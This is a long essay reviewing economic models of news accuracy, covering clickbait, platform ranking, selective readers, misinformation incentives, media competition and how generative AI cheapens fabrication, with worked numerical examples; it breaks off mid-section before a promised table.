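The platform can change this outcome by ranking clickbait lower. If a creator using it alone got 55 readers instead of 65, plain headlines would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Readers could have the same effect by clicking on clickbait less often. Professional norms are enough to prevent clickbait only when editors care more about them than about the readers they would lose by following them.

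### How a platform divides attention

A platform funded by advertising also has to decide how much of its users' attention to sell. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, study a platform that can show people either advertisements, which earn money now, or creators' work, which gives creators a reason to make better content. Better content keeps people on the platform and lets it show more advertisements.

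In this model, creators put in more effort when more people see what they make, and the quality of each item is its creator's effort multiplied by their ability. Viewers value quality only in the topic that interests them. The platform can measure the quality of each item, so creators gain nothing from tricks. Measuring quality gives this platform a considerable advantage over the one in Immorlica and colleagues' model, where the platform ranks by engagement.

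Suppose a quarter of all viewers are interested in cooking. Each of them gains 1 for every unit of quality, and watching any item costs a viewer 0.1 in time. A cook's effort equals the square root of the share of viewers reached. If the platform can see everyone's abilities and interests, its best policy is as follows:

- It never shows cooks with an ability below 0.2, because even if all the cooking fans watched, the result wouldn't be worth their time.
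- It shows cooks with an ability between 0.2 and 0.4 to all the cooking fans and to nobody else.
- It shows cooks with an ability between 0.4 and 0.8 to some people who have no interest in cooking as well.
- It shows cooks with an ability of 0.8 or more to everyone.

A cook with an ability of 0.6 reaches 56 percent of viewers. More than half of that audience doesn't care about cooking and would be better off not watching. But the larger audience raises the quality of the cook's work from 0.30 to 0.45. The cooking fans gain slightly more from this than the other viewers lose, and the platform turns the difference into extra advertising. A platform may therefore make irrelevant recommendations deliberately, even when it knows exactly what each person likes.

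This policy puts small topics at a disadvantage. If only 4 percent of viewers were interested in cooking, the platform would show no cook with ability below 0.5. The threshold is even higher when the platform can't observe creators' abilities or how much viewers value quality. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that privacy rules could reduce the variety of content, but that the remaining viewers would benefit because the platform could fill less of their time with advertisements.

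The platform can also pay creators directly. If an advertiser pays one cent for a view and a creator values that view at 0.6 cents, the platform earns more by selling the view and paying the creator 0.6 cents than by giving the creator the view. Creators usually value each extra view less as their audience grows. Chen and colleagues find that, in that case, the platform rewards creators below a certain ability only with exposure. Above that level, creators' audiences stop growing and they receive money instead.

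A platform that earns more from each advertisement relies more on paying creators and makes fewer irrelevant recommendations. A law that made targeted advertising less profitable could therefore lead a platform to show people more content that doesn't interest them.

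## Can readers keep outlets accurate by checking what they read?

Readers can keep outlets accurate if enough of them seek out good reporting. But finding it takes effort, and readers make that effort only when it noticeably improves what they read. They may also misjudge a story, or keep following outlets they chose without much thought.

### When it pays to be selective

In the model by Chujyo and colleagues, outlets publish m items and each reader looks at a fraction σ of them. A passive reader picks items at random. A selective reader reads poor items only after the good ones run out. Telling good items from poor ones lowers the selective reader's payoff by c_A. A good item is worth b_H to a reader and a poor one b_L.

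Suppose 20 outlets publish one item each and every reader has time for 10, so σ is 0.5. The table shows how much a reader gains by being selective, before subtracting the cost.

| Careful outlets out of 20 | Good items a passive reader sees | Good items a selective reader sees | Gain if b_H − b_L = 1 | Gain if b_H − b_L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
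| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 18 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 19 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Selecting helps little when good items are rare, because there are few to find, or when they are common, because a passive reader finds them anyway. If x is the fraction of items that are good, then

extra good items = m × x × (1 − σ), when x is below σ

extra good items = m × σ × (1 − x), when x is above σ

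Both expressions reach their largest value, m × σ × (1 − σ), when x equals σ. Each extra good item replaces a poor one, which is worth b_H − b_L to the reader. Selective reading therefore never pays if

m × σ × (1 − σ) × (b_H − b_L) < c_A

In that case readers stop selecting, careful outlets get no more views than careless ones, and quality collapses. In one of the paper's cases, m is 20, σ is 0.5, the benefit gap is 1 and c_A is 10. The left side of the condition is then 5, which is less than c_A, so every outlet ends up careless, however many were careful at the start. Higher advertising rates wouldn't prevent the collapse, because outlets' income and costs don't appear in the condition.

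In another case, the benefit gap is 3 and c_A is 2, so the left side is 15 and quality can survive. If there are 100 readers, each view earns an outlet 1, and careful work costs 2, then about 93 percent of outlets are careful in equilibrium, although fewer than 4 percent of readers are selective.

This small number of selective readers is enough because all their views go to careful outlets. Just under four readers choose 10 items each, which makes about 37 views. That gives each of the nearly 19 careful outlets two extra views, exactly enough to make careful work worthwhile. The other readers have no reason to become selective, because about 9.3 of their 10 items are already good. Replacing the remaining 0.7 with good items would be worth 2 to them, which is equal to the cost of selecting.

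If careful work cost 4 instead of 2, the share of selective readers would double to about 7 percent, but the share of careful outlets would stay at 93 percent. If selecting cost 1 instead of 2, the share of careful outlets would rise to about 97 percent. In this equilibrium, content quality depends on how hard it is for readers to choose well, and the cost of careful work affects only how many readers are selective.

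### Why quality can still collapse

Even in the favourable case, a market of careless outlets and passive readers is stable. If only one outlet in 20 is careful, selecting gains a reader 1.5 but costs 2, so nobody does it. The careful outlet gets no extra views and stops being careful. With two careful outlets, selecting gains a reader 3, but the outlets lose money until enough readers notice and start to select. Recovery depends on whether readers do so before the outlets stop being careful. The tipping point is about 7 percent careful outlets and 4 percent selective readers.

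Chujyo and colleagues found that most starting points in this case lead to the good outcome. The share of careful outlets rises and falls along the way, because readers become more selective when quality slips and less selective when it recovers. They conclude that lasting quality doesn't depend on favourable starting conditions. That seems too strong, since collapse is always possible in their model and lasting quality does depend on a good start in a third case.

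When careful work is expensive compared with the income from views, selective readers can't keep every outlet accurate. In an example with 10 readers, each view earns 0.12 and careful work costs 1. Even if every reader is selective, only 60 percent of outlets will be careful, and quality collapses if fewer than 40 percent are careful at the start. This happens because selective readers who run out of good items fill their remaining time with poor ones. When 20 percent of outlets are careful, each of those gets 10 views and each careless outlet gets 3.75. The extra 6.25 views earn 0.75, which doesn't cover the cost of careful work.

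The model may overstate how much readers gain from having more outlets. Because σ is a fraction, doubling the number of items doubles the number each person reads. If people instead had time for only 10 items, the left side of the condition in the collapse case would rise from 5 with 20 items to 9.9 with 1,000, but it would never reach the cost of 10, however many outlets there were.

### Readers who want the truth but click on falsehoods

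Selective readers in that model always recognise good work. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2024) models readers who want accurate stories but can't always tell which ones are accurate. In its repeated game, an outlet publishes a true or false story, a reader engages with it or ignores it, and the outlet takes that response into account when choosing the next story.

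Suppose an outlet publishes a false story 10 percent of the time after the reader ignores its last one, and 90 percent of the time after the reader clicks. Then

share of stories that are false = 0.1 + 0.8 × share of stories the reader clicks

This holds whatever the reader's habits are. Stewart and colleagues prove a general version, adapted from research on "extortion" strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game too, one player can fix a relationship between the two players' payoffs that the other can't change.

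At this outlet, 18 percent of the stories a reader gets are false if they click 10 percent of them, and 66 percent are false if they click 70 percent. A reader who can't recognise falsehoods is equally likely to click a true story and a false one at any given moment. But if they spend half the time clicking at each rate, they click 57 percent of the false stories overall and only 28 percent of the true ones. Someone who saw only these totals would think the reader preferred falsehoods.

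If a true story is worth 1 to this reader and a false one is worth −1, the best steady habit is to click a quarter of the stories, 30 percent of which would then be false. An attentive reader would settle near that level. An inattentive reader's clicking rate drifts, because they hardly notice whether their recent reading was worthwhile. If they click less, the outlet publishes more true stories, which encourages them to click more, and then the outlet publishes more false stories again.

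Readers in the simulations try new habits at random and tend to keep those that serve them better. Among readers who want the truth, highly attentive ones engage more with true stories, even at an outlet that tries to spread falsehoods, while less attentive ones engage more with false stories. The effect is weaker when the outlet can respond only to a whole group's clicks, not each person's, and when readers can more often judge a headline directly.

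The outlet in these simulations benefits only when people engage with its falsehoods. Stewart and colleagues also considered outlets that wanted only engagement, as a site that sells advertising more nearly does. When these outlets tried strategies without assuming what readers preferred, true stories got more engagement. But an outlet that wrongly assumed readers preferred falsehoods published more of them whenever engagement rose. Its false stories then got more engagement, which seemed to confirm the assumption.

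### What people clicked and what they said they wanted

To test the theory, Stewart and colleagues took the 25 most recent stories from each of 20 mainstream sites and 20 misinformation sites. They recorded each story's Facebook engagement and asked 1,000 Americans to rate 20 headlines each for accuracy. Stories rated as more accurate got more engagement at mainstream sites and less at misinformation sites, but both relationships were weak, with average correlations of 0.13 and −0.11.

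To test whether the result at misinformation sites arose because their readers like falsehoods, the researchers also surveyed 511 members of the public, 124 of whom said they regularly used such sites, and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to them. All these groups were more willing to click on and share headlines they thought were accurate. The pattern also held when professional fact-checkers judged the accuracy, and in a separate survey that didn't ask for accuracy ratings first.

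These results fit the theory, but they don't show that any outlet changed its mix of stories after engagement rose. People also may not click on the headlines they say they would. Lurid false headlines might tempt people to click against their better judgment, which would produce the same results without any strategy by the outlet. A stronger test would follow individual outlets over time and check whether falsehoods become more common after popular stories.

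### Checking a story before sharing it

Readers also affect accuracy through what they share. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (Danenberg and Fudenberg, 2026) models a platform where one person at a time sees a random story, decides how closely to examine it and then whether to share it. Each share adds copies of the story to the platform. People like sharing true and interesting stories and dislike sharing false ones, and examining a story takes effort. When too few stories are true, people stop examining and sharing stories.

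If sharing is worthwhile, the best amount of attention for a reader is

attention = (loss from sharing a falsehood × chance that the story is false × plausibility) / (2 × cost of attention)

Plausibility is the share of falsehoods that aren't obvious, and attention is the chance that a reader spots a falsehood of this kind. Because attention only helps with these falsehoods, people examine stories more closely when falsehoods are common and convincing.

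As a result, less convincing falsehoods can sometimes spread further. Suppose four out of five stories are false. If all the falsehoods are plausible, readers examine stories closely enough to catch 75 percent of them and share the other 25 percent. If only two-thirds are plausible, readers recognise the other third at a glance. But they examine the remaining stories less closely and catch only half of the plausible falsehoods, so they share a third of all the falsehoods they see. Danenberg and Fudenberg suggest that this could partly explain why some propagandists make little attempt to be believable. They also warn that flagging only a few false stories could do more harm than flagging none.

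The feed in this example is extremely unreliable. When readers have a settled habit of sharing, the model's assumptions allow such a reversal only if more than half of the very interesting stories are false. The reversal can happen in one other situation, when a platform settles at a point where people are undecided about sharing very interesting stories. If falsehoods then become less convincing, sharing becomes more attractive, and false stories build up until people are undecided again.

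Sharing often improves the mix of stories. Suppose people post one new true story and one new false one in each period, and each share adds five copies. Half of the stories would be true if nobody shared anything, but about 79 percent are true if readers share every true story they see and 30 percent of the false ones. But suppose half of the true stories and 90 percent of the false ones are very interesting, and people share only very interesting stories that they don't recognise as false. If they fail to recognise 70 percent of the falsehoods, they share 63 percent of the false stories they see and only 50 percent of the true ones. Adding more copies per share then makes the platform less accurate. Readers become more careful as accuracy falls, which limits the decline.

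Two platforms that start out the same can end up very different, because early stories influence what people share and how carefully they check it. Danenberg and Fudenberg cite two Reddit communities about Covid-19 that began with similar users and posts. After Reddit made one official and moderated it more strictly, it attracted people interested in science, while the other became a centre for conspiracy theories. The communities diverged early, but the stricter moderation continued, so their later differences may not be lasting effects of an early shock.

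### When there are too many new claims to check

Other people's checks help too, since a claim that has passed through several careful people is more likely to be true. *The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas* (McAdams, 2026) models this filtering. In the model, people hear claims from producers and from one another. They have an imperfect private sense of whether each claim is true, and they keep only those that seem likely enough. Producers earn money each time someone keeps one of their claims.

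In McAdams's numerical example, only 20 percent of new claims are true. Keeping a true claim has a payoff of 4 and keeping a false one has a payoff of −2, so people keep a claim when they think it has at least a one in three chance of being true. Out of 100 claims, a typical person would keep about 8 of the 20 true ones and 9 of the 80 false ones, so about 48 percent of what they keep is true. If they passed those claims to someone who judged them the same way, about 59 percent of what that person kept would be true.

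McAdams proves that collective knowledge becomes less accurate as new claims arrive faster, even if the new claims are no worse than before. Each claim passes through fewer people, so it gets less filtering. People then hear less reliable claims from others, so they listen to others less, which weakens the filtering further. Producers also earn less from each claim.

The change can be sudden in one version of the example, where listening to others has a constant cost up to a limit, so people tend to listen either as much as they can or hardly at all. The table shows the best lasting outcome in this version as production becomes cheaper. The last two columns are in the model's own units.

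| Production cost (parameter) | True share of what people keep | New claims per producer | Producers' profit | People's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 67% | 2.45 | 0.376 | 0.526 |
| 1/9 | 66% | 2.72 | 0.412 | 0.450 |
| 1/10 | 50% | 1.95 | 0.190 | 0.196 |

When the cost falls from 1/8 to 1/9, producers make more claims and more money, but the public is slightly worse off. When it falls to 1/10, people stop listening to one another, and producers lose more than half of their profit. In another version, where the cost of listening rises smoothly, the share of claims that are true falls only from 65.5 to 63.5 percent over the same range, and profits keep rising. So the sudden drop depends on what the model assumes about the cost of listening.

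Producers in this model can't choose how accurate their claims are, so the decline doesn't come from anyone lying or cutting quality. The model also assumes that people judge each claim independently. McAdams notes that if everyone checked the same source, such as Wikipedia, they would all keep or reject the same claims. Passing a claim on would then add no filtering.

### How well readers can tell true from false

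In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) tested how well Americans recognise true political news. Each month, a panel of journalists chose the three most important stories about the federal government from the Reuters news agency. The researchers combined these with three false stories, which came from the fact-checking site Snopes or were written by the journalists to be convincing. About 15,000 people took part in surveys over 11 months and earned money for picking out the true stories.

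Angelucci and Prat estimated from the answers that 82 percent of people would choose the true story from a typical pair of one true and one false. They also estimated how sure people were, because half would choose correctly if everyone guessed. About 47 percent would put the odds at 9 to 1 or better in favour of the true story, 3 percent would be equally sure of the false one, and the rest would be less certain.

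Capozza and colleagues conclude that unreliable information may do more harm by leaving people uncertain than by making them believe falsehoods. Uncertainty can weaken outlets' incentives to be accurate, for example when false-news sites make readers sceptical of legitimate ones.

Political loyalty mattered less than demographic differences. People were about 2 percentage points more likely to choose the true story when it reflected well on their own party than when it reflected badly on it. An older, white, college-educated man with a high income was 18 points more likely to choose correctly than a younger, non-white woman with a lower income and no degree. The chance of a correct answer also fell by 2 to 3 points for each month after the story appeared, as memory faded.

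These figures are probably an upper limit for everyday news. The true stories were the month's most important, so many participants had probably seen them several times. Few people have a second source for a report on a local planning dispute, so the probability of detecting a false one may be much lower than the survey suggests. The researchers also can't say whether people have become better or worse at telling true stories from false ones over time.

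### The outlets people follow and the outlets they want

Readers who can recognise good reporting still have to choose outlets that supply it. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users. At the start, the news pages that participants followed were, on average, more partisan and less reliable than the ones they said they wanted. Participants judged the pages' political slant fairly well but were much less accurate about reliability. Most had found their pages through suggestions from friends or Facebook, not by searching for them.

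The researchers showed some participants a menu of popular news pages that they could follow or unfollow with a single click. Although these participants received no new information and no payment to make changes, 71 percent of them added or removed at least one page. Another group received information about how reliable their pages were but no menu, and the information had no detectable effect on which pages they followed.

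On average, people who used the menu ended up with less partisan pages that were closer to what they had said they wanted. When the menu included information about reliability, the pages also became more reliable. The changes were still there four weeks later. Among participants who let the researchers track their browsing, following a page through the menu more than doubled the chance of visiting that outlet's site in the next month.

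Some participants might have chosen respectable outlets to please the researchers. To check this, the researchers had one group withdraw permission to see which pages they followed. The group then made their choices, and the researchers asked for permission again only at the end. This group's results were similar.

The gap also appears beyond Facebook pages. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) cites earlier research in which social media users often engaged with content they didn't endorse. A platform that ranks by engagement would treat that engagement as a sign of what users want.

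In Chujyo and colleagues' terms, the menu lowered c_A, the cost of being selective. The Facebook experiment was far too small to affect outlets' income, so it can't show whether they would have responded with better reporting. It does suggest that an outlet that improves its accuracy is unlikely to gain many new followers soon, because people who received reliability information about the pages they followed made no detectable changes until they were given a menu.

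## When does competition make reporting more accurate?

Competition makes reporting more accurate when rivals expose an outlet's errors or offer its readers a better alternative. People may trust a town's only newspaper less after it publishes a false story, but those who want to know what the council did will probably keep reading it. If a second paper covers the council, they can switch.

### Customers need an alternative

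*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) studies firms whose customers can't see how much effort goes into what they buy. Some firms are always careless, while others choose how hard to work. Even a careful firm sometimes disappoints a customer through bad luck.

A good reputation can remove a firm's reason to work hard if it has no rivals, an argument that Hörner takes from the economist Bengt Holmström. Suppose a careful firm satisfies its customers 90 percent of the time and a careless one 50 percent, and customers start out thinking that either kind is equally likely. After ten good results, they are 99.7 percent sure that the firm is careful. One bad result lowers that to 98.6 percent, and the chance they give to a good result next time falls only from 89.9 to 89.4 percent. Because they blame bad luck, the firm's income hardly changes. The firm would then gain by saving effort, so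 customers can't expect it to work hard forever.

Rivals change this because customers compare the firm with the alternatives. If another firm has a spotless record and charges the same price, a difference of half a percentage point is reason enough to switch. Hörner proves that when firms of the same age charge the same price and the good ones always work hard, only firms without a single bad result keep their customers. This gives firms a strong reason to be careful, but in the example, one careful firm in ten still loses all its customers each period through bad luck alone.

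Hörner's result also holds only if careful work costs little and has visible effects. If half of all new firms are good and the discount factor is 0.9, careful work can cost at most 8 percent of what a good result is worth to a customer. If careless firms satisfied customers 70 percent of the time instead of 50, the limit would fall to 2 percent. A switching cost can also undo Hörner's result, because reputations eventually become so strong that one disappointment isn't worth the trouble of leaving. A firm also has less to lose from a bad result if it can keep its customers by cutting its price.

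New firms in this model, as in Shapiro's, start at a loss and recover the money later through higher prices. A free outlet has to recover it by gaining readers instead, so new readers must be able to recognise an outlet that has served others well.

### Rivals in the honesty condition

If some readers stay, so that a caught outlet keeps a fraction k of its future value, the honesty condition becomes

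g/h ≤ d × p × (1 − k)/(1 − d)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a detection probability of 0.1, the limit is 0.9 × (1 − k). In the earlier example with three outlets, the temptation to mislead was 0.8 times normal income, so an outlet would mislead its readers if k, the share of its value it could count on keeping, exceeded one-ninth.

A new rival can lower k by giving disappointed readers an alternative, but it also raises the temptation. The table combines the temptations from the earlier example with invented values of k. With only one rival, half of a caught outlet's value survives, perhaps because many of the outlet's readers dislike the rival's politics.

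| Outlets | Temptation (g/h) | Value kept if caught (k) | Limit | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | No |

Adding a third outlet makes honest reporting profitable, but adding a fourth reverses this. The pattern could be different with other numbers, but the example shows why it is hard to say in general whether more competition makes reporting more accurate.

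### Rivals who expose errors

Rivals can also make an outlet's misleading reports more likely to be detected. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) modelled this in *Media Bias and Reputation*, assuming that readers want only the truth but can't tell which outlets are good at finding it.

Suppose readers think there is a 60 percent chance that their town's finances are sound. A good outlet always discovers the truth and reports it. An ordinary outlet's evidence is right 70 percent of the time. An ordinary outlet that reported its evidence honestly would announce trouble 46 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a good one. If readers initially see a 30 percent chance that an outlet is good, a report of trouble would therefore lower their estimate to 27 percent, while a reassuring report would raise it to 32 percent.

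In the model, an outlet that wants to seem accurate has a reason to tell readers what they already believe. If readers never learned the truth, an ordinary outlet would hide about 13 percent of its findings of trouble, just enough for its mix of reports to match a good outlet's. Readers in the model get no pleasure from having their beliefs confirmed, and eliminating the slant could leave both them and the outlets better off.

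The outlet slants its reports less when readers are likely to learn the truth, because a wrong report would then prove that it is ordinary. If its future income is proportional to readers' belief that it is good, and it starts with the same view of the town's finances as they do, it reports honestly when readers have at least a 38 percent chance of learning the truth.

Gentzkow and Shapiro then add competitors. One outlet gets the story first, and the others learn the truth and publish honest follow-ups, because false ones would damage their own reputations. Suppose readers have a 10 percent chance of learning the truth on their own and a 10 percent chance of reading each rival's follow-up. With three rivals, readers' total chance of learning the truth is 34 percent, and the first outlet still slants its report. With four, the chance is 41 percent, and the first outlet no longer slants its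 report.

Competing outlets correct each other's false stories only if they have different owners. When one company owns them all and they share a reputation, each confirms the original story whether or not it is true, so adding more outlets doesn't make reporting more accurate.

Even a little exposure could reverse the earlier finding that honesty fails with four or more outlets. Suppose each rival has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing to an outlet's readers that a story is false, and all readers who discover they were misled leave. With four outlets, the limit rises from 0.9 to 1.14, above the temptation of 1.0. With ten, it reaches 1.60, above a temptation of 1.5. Outlets then do better by being honest, however many there are. But a rival that copies a false story doesn't expose it, so this would not happen among outlets that take their news from one another.

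To look for an effect of competition, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how unequally local television news stations in 58 markets divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore before the 2000 American presidential election. The imbalance was about a third of a standard deviation lower for each additional station with local news in a market, and adjusting for the market's population and income barely changed the estimate. However, equal time isn't the same as accuracy, and a comparison between markets can't show that the extra stations caused the balance.

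### Readers who enjoy agreement

In Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004), in *The Market for News*, readers like news that confirms their beliefs, and competition doesn't remove the slant. Newspapers in this model slant stories by leaving facts out. A reader is less satisfied when the price is higher, when the paper slants more, and when the report is further from what they believed. The paper that suits them best therefore prints

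reported news = (φ × reader's belief + χ × data)/(φ + χ)

Here φ measures how much readers want the news to agree with their beliefs, and χ measures how much they dislike slant. If φ and χ are equal, a newspaper reports 4 when the data show 2 and readers believed the value was 6.

If all readers shared that belief, a second paper would print the same 4. The two papers would compete only on price, which would fall to the cost of production. A more accurate paper would lose readers because they would like it less. If readers wanted only accuracy, even a single newspaper would report the data without slant. In both cases, competition would lower the price of news without making it more accurate.

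Competition can increase slant when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs are evenly spread between −1 and 1, with φ and χ both equal to 1. A single paper slants towards 0, the middle of that range, while two competing papers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the beliefs of their most extreme readers. If the data show 0.4, the single paper reports 0.2, and the two competitors report −0.55 and 0.95.

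The two newspapers move so far apart to avoid a price war, which is also why Jann and Schottmüller's outlets are inaccurate. If both newspapers were free, they would no longer have this motive, and each could gain readers by moving towards the middle. The prediction of extreme positions may therefore fit subscription news better than free websites.

Someone who reads both newspapers can still get an accurate picture. If there are ten relevant facts about the economy, six encouraging and four worrying, the optimistic paper might omit three worrying facts and the pessimistic one three encouraging facts. Each paper misleads its own readers, but a person who reads both learns all ten facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer call this person a "conscientious reader". Reading both works only if the papers omit facts without inventing any and slant in opposite directions. On a subject where almost everyone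 agrees, such as a disliked foreign country, both papers omit the same facts, so reading the second doesn't help. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences between readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

It is hard to tell from readers' behaviour which of the two theories fits. In a 1979 experiment, people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the results supported their own views. A taste for agreement could explain this, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that someone who only wanted the truth would also trust a surprising result less. The difference matters when a rival exposes an outlet's error, because readers who want the truth will think less of the outlet, while those who enjoy agreement may not care.

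### One reader and two biased sources

Readers may benefit from comparing two sources even when neither is trustworthy. Sanesi and Vaccari model two sources that know the facts but want the reader to make opposite decisions. The penalty for lying grows as a source's report gets further from the truth, for instance because a bigger lie carries a greater legal risk.

Suppose a town is voting on a new stadium, and the town's only newspaper belongs to a developer. Whatever the stadium is worth to residents, it is worth $1 million more to the developer. A report that misses the true value to residents by x million dollars costs the newspaper 0.5 × x² million. If every value is equally likely, then in the equilibrium that Sanesi and Vaccari consider most plausible, the newspaper reports a benefit of $0.5 million whenever the true value is between −$0.5 million and $0.5 million. Residents approve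 the stadium each time, which is a mistake whenever the true value is negative. At −$0.5 million, the developer's gain of $0.5 million equals the cost of the lie, so lying isn't worthwhile at lower values.

Now an equally determined opponent of the stadium starts a second newspaper. Both papers tell the truth when the value is outside the same range, and inside it each sometimes lies. Residents would do better than before even if they ignored the new paper, because competition makes the old one sometimes tell the truth inside that range. Using both reports helps them further, although they will now sometimes reject a stadium worth building.

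The two newspapers in this example are mirror images. Sanesi and Vaccari show that when competitors are not, readers gain from a newcomer if it loses enough by lying. A newcomer that loses little by lying still restrains its rival, but it adds more errors of its own.

Scepticism could also protect readers when there is only one newspaper. If residents rejected the stadium whenever the paper reported a benefit below about $1.41 million, the paper would never gain from lying about a bad stadium, and residents would always decide correctly. Sanesi and Vaccari rule out this outcome with an assumption about how readers interpret reports, so their case for competition depends partly on how sceptical readers are without it.

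Decisions that are better for readers can also lower the total benefit to everyone. If the stadium would cost residents $0.2 million, the developer would gain $0.8 million from it, and the lie needed to win approval would cost the newspaper $0.245 million, the three together would be $0.355 million better off with the lie. The total benefit would then be higher with the lie unless the stadium's opponents lost more than that.

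The model has no prices or limits on attention, and the reader always sees both reports. It therefore leaves out the main harm in Chen and Suen's model, where each new outlet reduces the attention the others get.

### Readers who don't know which outlet is competent

Whether competition makes reporting more accurate can depend on whether people choose to read one outlet or several. In *Media market structure and confirmatory news* (Panova, 2026), neither readers nor outlets know how competent each outlet is. A competent outlet always learns the truth, while a less competent one may be wrong. Outlets earn advertising income for each reader, so they want to seem competent enough for people to come back.

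In Panova's model, outlets report honestly only if readers are likely enough to learn the truth afterwards. The table uses the model's formulas to show how likely that must be when a less competent outlet is right 75 percent of the time.

| Readers' confidence in the expected answer | Chance needed with one outlet | Chance needed with two outlets |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 45% |
| 85% | 90% | 71% |
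| 87% | 98% | 98% |

At 80 percent, a single outlet's news is still more reliable than readers' own guess, so it can report a surprising finding without losing them unless they learn that it was wrong. When there are two outlets and they disagree, readers know that one of them is less competent. If they never learn which one was right, they follow only the one that told them what they expected. Each outlet therefore risks losing its whole audience by reporting a surprise, and competition makes honesty harder.

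At 85 percent, readers abandon a single outlet after it reports an unconfirmed surprise. But if two outlets report the same surprise, readers find them credible enough to keep reading both. Competition therefore makes it easier for an outlet to report a surprising finding honestly, because its rival may have found the same thing. At 87 percent, readers leave even when both outlets report the same surprise, so the second outlet makes no difference.

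Panova suggests that competition improves news about subjects on which people have fairly firm expectations, such as the weather, and worsens it on controversial ones, such as climate change. In this example, competition helps only within a narrow range, from about 83 to 87 percent. The model also assumes that everyone starts with the same belief, which seems unrealistic for most controversies.

### Being first or being right

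Competition can also push outlets to publish before they have checked a story. On April 18, 2013, the New York Post put two men on its front page under the headline "Bag Men" and hinted that they had bombed the Boston Marathon. Both were innocent. Pant and Trombetta (2025), in *The newsroom dilemma*, examine when the fear of losing a scoop outweighs the wish for a good reputation.

An outlet in the model starts with a tip that may be wrong. It can publish at once or spend money on research that reveals the truth. Only capable outlets can do the research, and its cost varies from story to story. Readers see which outlet published first and eventually learn who was right, but they don't see how much research an outlet did.

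Suppose the tip is right 70 percent of the time, the cost of research is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and it is worth 1 to an outlet for readers to be certain that it is capable. An outlet without rivals almost never does research, because the tip is probably right anyway and readers can't tell a checked story from an unchecked one that happens to be right.

With two outlets, the one that publishes second and is right must have done the research, so readers know it is capable. If being first is worth 0.2, a capable outlet does research whenever the cost is below about 0.4, which is the case for about one story in five. As being first becomes more valuable, outlets do less research, and when it is worth 1 they do almost none. Pant and Trombetta therefore expect competition to harm reporting on breaking news, such as a terrorist attack, and to improve slower investigations.

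The improvement depends on what readers can see. If they don't notice who published first, an outlet gets no credit for waiting. If they can see exactly how long each outlet took, even an outlet without rivals can prove that it did the research. In both cases, competition only adds pressure to publish early.

Better tips can also leave readers worse off. When first reports are usually right, readers give an outlet less credit for a correct story, so it has less reason to do the research. If enough readers would rather wait for a correct story, the loss of research hurts readers more than the better tips help them.

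Pant and Trombetta contrast their result with a 2023 model by Shahanaghi, in which competition strengthens an outlet's incentive to misreport. Outlets in Shahanaghi's model build a reputation for publishing correct stories, while outlets in Pant and Trombetta's model build a reputation for being able to do research.

### The assumptions that decide the direction

The models' conclusions depend on whether errors are exposed, whether readers value accuracy, whether they can leave an outlet that fails them, and whether they compare sources. Weather forecasting meets all four conditions unusually well. Everyone finds out the next day whether it rained, few people want a flattering forecast, and anyone can check another forecast in seconds. Studies that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite found that when forecasters gave a 20 percent chance of rain or snow, it fell about 20 percent of the time.

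Reporting on a foreign war may meet none of these conditions. The facts can take years to emerge, and many readers want their side to be winning. Readers may also have no other outlet in their language, or may never look at one. A new outlet could repeat the familiar account and take readers from existing outlets. It would be more likely to improve accuracy if it had its own reporters at the front and an audience that also read its rivals.

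## What does generative AI change in these models?

Generative AI makes it much cheaper to publish something that looks like reporting, but does less to cut the cost of finding out what happened. Suppose a reported story about a town council costs $300, with $30 for an hour of writing and $270 for a day at the meeting and on the phone. An invented story needs only the hour of writing. If software brings the cost of writing close to zero, the reported story still costs about $270, while the invented one costs a few cents.

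AI changes other quantities in the models too, and not always for the worse. A fabricated article or photograph can look as professional as a real one, which makes good sources harder to recognise. But readers can also ask an assistant to compare a claim with other sources, and outlets can check their own facts more cheaply. A search engine that answers a question itself may send fewer visitors to the outlets whose reporting it used. In the honesty condition, cheaper fabrication raises the gain from misleading readers (g), lost visitors reduce the income an honest outlet has to protect (h), and the detection probability (p) could rise or fall.

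Outlets copied much of their online news even before generative AI tools existed. Capozza and colleagues cite research on French online news media in 2013, when less than a third of the content was original reporting. Generative AI also makes it practical to rewrite an article's text for each reader, whereas outlets used to personalise mainly which stories they showed and how they presented them.

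### When falsehoods cost less than reporting

*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models a market of many small outlets that can each publish truthful reports, falsehoods or both. A falsehood costs a fraction θ of what a truthful report costs. A share ω of readers recognise every falsehood without effort and ignore it, while the rest can't tell falsehoods from truthful reports. Readers pay nothing, and outlets earn advertising income in proportion to the time people spend with them.

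A truthful report can attract all readers, and a falsehood only the share 1 − ω who can't recognise it. For the same money, however, an outlet can publish 1/θ falsehoods. If both groups of readers value new information equally, no outlet publishes falsehoods as long as

ω + θ > 1

If 60 percent of readers can recognise falsehoods, for example, falsehoods appear once they cost less than 40 percent as much as truthful reports. They don't take over completely, because truthful reports become scarce and readers who can recognise them give each one more time. The market settles where

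false share of new content = 1 − [ωθ / ((1 − ω)(1 − θ))]^(1/(1 − σ))

The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how much more time people spend reading when there is more to read. The table uses the model's formulas with ω = 0.6 and σ = 0.5. It shows output relative to a market without falsehoods, before any change in what society already knows.

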